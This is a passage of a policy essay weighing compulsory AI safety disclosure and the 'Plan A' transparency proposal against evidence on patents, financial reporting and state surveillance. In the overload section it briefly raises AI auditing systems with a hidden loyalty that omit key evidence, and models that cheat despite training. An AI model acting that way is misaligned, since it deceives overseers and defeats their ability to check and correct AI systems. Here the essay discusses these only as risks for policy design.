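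In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014), Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen tracked visitors to software sellers' websites and found that only one or two in every 1,000 shoppers opened the licence agreement.

Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil had already offered a partial answer in *Full Disclosure* (2007). They think disclosure works when people see the information while making a decision and can easily act on it. The disclosing organisation must also notice that people's choices have changed and respond by changing its behaviour. Los Angeles seemed to show this in 1998, when it began requiring restaurants to display a letter grade for hygiene by the entrance. Diners could quickly use the grade to choose where to eat, which gave a restaurant with a C a reason to improve its hygiene.

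*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) linked Los Angeles's restaurant hygiene grades to a 20 per cent fall in hospital admissions for foodborne illness, but later work has not supported this result. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found the same apparent fall in nearby counties that hadn't changed their grading. A large salmonella outbreak had raised admissions across southern California shortly before Los Angeles introduced the grades.

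Even so, Ben-Shahar and Schneider's criticism applies only partly to AI. They write mainly about ordinary people who face an unfamiliar choice, but journalists, insurers, corporate customers and rival engineers also read a developer's safety documents. One expert who finds a broken promise can alert everybody else. The criticism is stronger if nobody can act on what the expert finds, or if the promises are too vague to break.

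Total research transparency would create an extreme version of the overload problem. No group of people could read 86 gigabytes of new material a day, so outsiders would mostly rely on AI systems to search it. If those systems shared a flaw or a hidden loyalty with the model being examined, their reports might leave out the most important evidence.

It's also unclear how much the published record would reveal about a model. The AI Futures Project argued in its reply to Krier that training code and data are much easier to audit than weights, which are still mostly uninterpretable. One commenter would rather have the weights, because several methods of studying a model need nothing else. He doubted that people could find the causes of cheating by reading the data, since companies already try hard to remove those causes and their models still cheat. The project's representative then acknowledged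 that most of the training data would stay in the opaque database, so people could not fully audit it themselves.

Confidential audits can mislead the public too, because people may think an auditor has judged a model safe when the audit covered only the company's procedures. A one-page summary in a standard format would help with both problems. It could give the results of the compulsory tests and list the important questions that nobody had tested.

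### Less money for research

Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, thinks compulsory disclosure would discourage companies from finding the remaining algorithms, because a company has less reason to pay for a discovery it must immediately give to its competitors. In the same criticism, which *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* quotes at length, he compares using a limit on progress to spread AI more widely with calling rent control a housing-supply policy.

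The AI Futures Project agrees that its proposal would reduce the commercial reward for new algorithms, but considers this an advantage. Nobody can undo the discovery of an algorithm, so the group would prefer that companies discover fewer of them. Whether weaker incentives count as a harm therefore depends partly on whether faster AI progress is desirable.

Companies would still have some incentive to do research, because they would be the first to use their discoveries and would keep their chips and customers. Bostrom adds that companies do research partly to keep up with the field, and that talented researchers often prefer employers who let them publish.

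The American Inventor's Protection Act of 1999 provides some evidence of how earlier disclosure affects research. It generally required officials to publish patent applications 18 months after filing, instead of waiting until they granted the patent. Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2023), in *Patent Publication and Innovation*, estimate that this brought disclosure forward by about a year and a half. They compared American patents with European patents that covered the same inventions but fell outside the reform.

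After the reform, later patents cited the American ones sooner and more often, which suggests that ideas spread faster. Very similar patents began to overlap less, and inventors abandoned fewer applications, so companies were probably duplicating less of each other's work. In their earlier working paper, Hegde and colleagues also found that companies more exposed to slow patent decisions increased their research spending by 4 per cent for each standard deviation of additional delay.

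Earlier publication also helped inventors find buyers. *Patent Publication and the Market for Ideas* found that the reform led companies to license biomedical inventions about 10 months sooner on average.

These results support publication, but a patent gives the inventor an exclusive right in return. A developer required to publish its algorithms under total research transparency would receive no such right. The reform also let inventors keep their applications secret for 18 months, which is a long time in AI. The studies therefore better support delayed publication with some legal protection than opening everyone's research at once.

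European accounting rules are closer to a mandate that gives companies nothing in return. Many countries require companies above a certain size to publish financial statements. *Reporting Regulation and Corporate Innovation* (Breuer, Leuz and Vanhaverbeke, 2019) used these thresholds to study how forced reporting affects innovation. It found that under forced reporting fewer companies innovated and the average company spent less on innovation, but total spending in the industry did not fall.

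A hypothetical industry shows how all three can be true. One large company has sales of $910 million, nine small ones have sales of $10 million each, and all ten spend 10 per cent of their sales on innovation, or $100 million in total. After a disclosure law, four of the small companies stop innovating, while the large one learns from its competitors' accounts and spends $4 million more on innovation. Total spending is still $100 million, but only six companies innovate, and the average share of sales spent on it across the ten companies has fallen from 10 to about 6 per cent.

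Breuer and colleagues found that other companies, especially larger ones, benefited from the published information. Evidence from a German reform that tightened enforcement supported their results. According to Chicago Booth's *Mandated Financial Disclosure Leads to Fewer Innovative Companies*, the losses fell mainly on smaller firms in niche markets with few competitors. The researchers acknowledge in an article for VoxEU that their method can miss benefits that reach other countries or industries.

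Financial statements reveal much less than source code does, so we cannot use the study to predict how much AI research would shrink, but its finding about large companies is more relevant. The AI Futures Project expects published algorithms to help smaller companies catch up. However, the biggest companies have the most chips, so they could make the most use of a small rival's ideas. A laboratory whose only advantage was a clever method might lose what made it worth funding. Total research transparency could then leave fewer serious competitors, contrary to one of its main aims.

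Current disclosure laws create little of this risk, because they let companies redact trade secrets and place their heaviest duties on the largest developers. A government that wanted methods published could reduce the damage by letting companies delay publication, paying for useful discoveries, or funding safety research that companies no longer found profitable.

### New powers for the state

A government has to watch companies' research to check that they disclose everything. Plan A relies partly on network taps, which copy or measure the data passing between computers. Krier objects that the plan "hands to the state the very structures needed for deep repression and control". He argues that governments were responsible for more of history's horrors than companies. He also argues that Plan A's checks would reveal a country that broke the agreement but would not prevent officials from abusing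 their new powers.

The AI Futures Project replied that the American government can already see inside datacenters. A president could direct a company's work under the Defense Production Act or block a model's release with export controls. In the group's view, Plan A would spread power by letting the public and foreign governments see what only the American government can demand to see now. Two days later, the group apologised for the reply's combative tone and removed one item from its list of misrepresentations, Krier's claim that a "cadre of elites" would decide which research to permit. It still considered the claim misleading.

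One commenter answered that a government loses political support when it uses emergency powers, and that it may lose in court. This matters because a president who wants to inspect a company today has to make a public decision that others can resist, whereas an official with a permanent tap may be able to look without making one.

American telephone companies show how outsiders can gain such access. A 1994 law requires them to build networks that the police can tap with a court order. In November 2024 American officials said that Chinese hackers had broken into several telecommunications companies and copied information about these court-ordered requests.

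Plan A would also reduce the privacy of people who use AI. A system helping with research related to engineered pandemics, for example, would have to log its work, and guards would carry the logs to the research sites for safety researchers to study. Some conversations about ordinary subjects would go there too. Customers could have their conversations deleted immediately only if they used models behind the frontier, so a lawyer or journalist might have to choose between immediate deletion and the most capable model.

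The AI Futures Project's best argument is that public evidence makes it harder for regulators to abuse their power. If an agency banned a training method and the company claimed the ban was political revenge, judges and outside researchers could examine the evidence. But publishing a company's research would not reveal which officials had read a customer's conversations. Krier also doubts that the plan would achieve its aim of letting the Chinese public see what its regulators were doing.

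The technology writer Ramez Naam goes further and calls Plan A "a recipe for authoritarianism". Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* but finds comparisons with twentieth-century dictatorships unreasonable, because free countries already impose heavy restrictions in wars and pandemics. He thinks the disagreement is mostly about whether superintelligence is coming soon. Someone who expects it may accept powers that would be outrageous if AI were an ordinary technology.

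Naam and Krier are both more favourable to limited disclosure. Naam supports third-party audits, and Krier agrees that governments could ask a lot more of AI companies within normal transparency policy. A quarterly risk summary gives a state little power over anyone. Permanent monitoring is much more dangerous, so a treaty should restrict monitoring devices to collecting what verification requires, such as the amount of traffic between chips. Officials should need a court order to see anything more. The law should require them to publish a record of their searches, and it should expire unless legislators renew it.

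### The same information in different hands

The table gives rough judgements for a developer that discloses its full safety results and a detailed account of its methods. Publishing summaries instead would greatly reduce the risks of misuse and lost investment, but could increase the risk of false assurance.

| Risk | Disclosure to the public | Disclosure to auditors only | Disclosure to government only |
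|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse and security | High: attackers receive the same details as defenders | Low to moderate: auditors become targets for spies | Moderate: agencies can lose secrets or use them for attacks |
| Distorted safety work | High if companies choose their own tests | Moderate: lower if auditors choose the tests | Moderate to high: companies fear punishment |
| False assurance | Moderate: few people read the documents, but experts can challenge them | Moderate to high: the public sees only a verdict | High: the public has to trust officials |
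| Weaker incentives to invest | High: rivals can copy the methods | Low if auditors keep them confidential | Low if officials keep them confidential |
| State power | Moderate: outsiders can check officials' evidence, but complete disclosure needs close monitoring | Low if auditors are independent of the state | High: only officials know what they have seen and how they use it |
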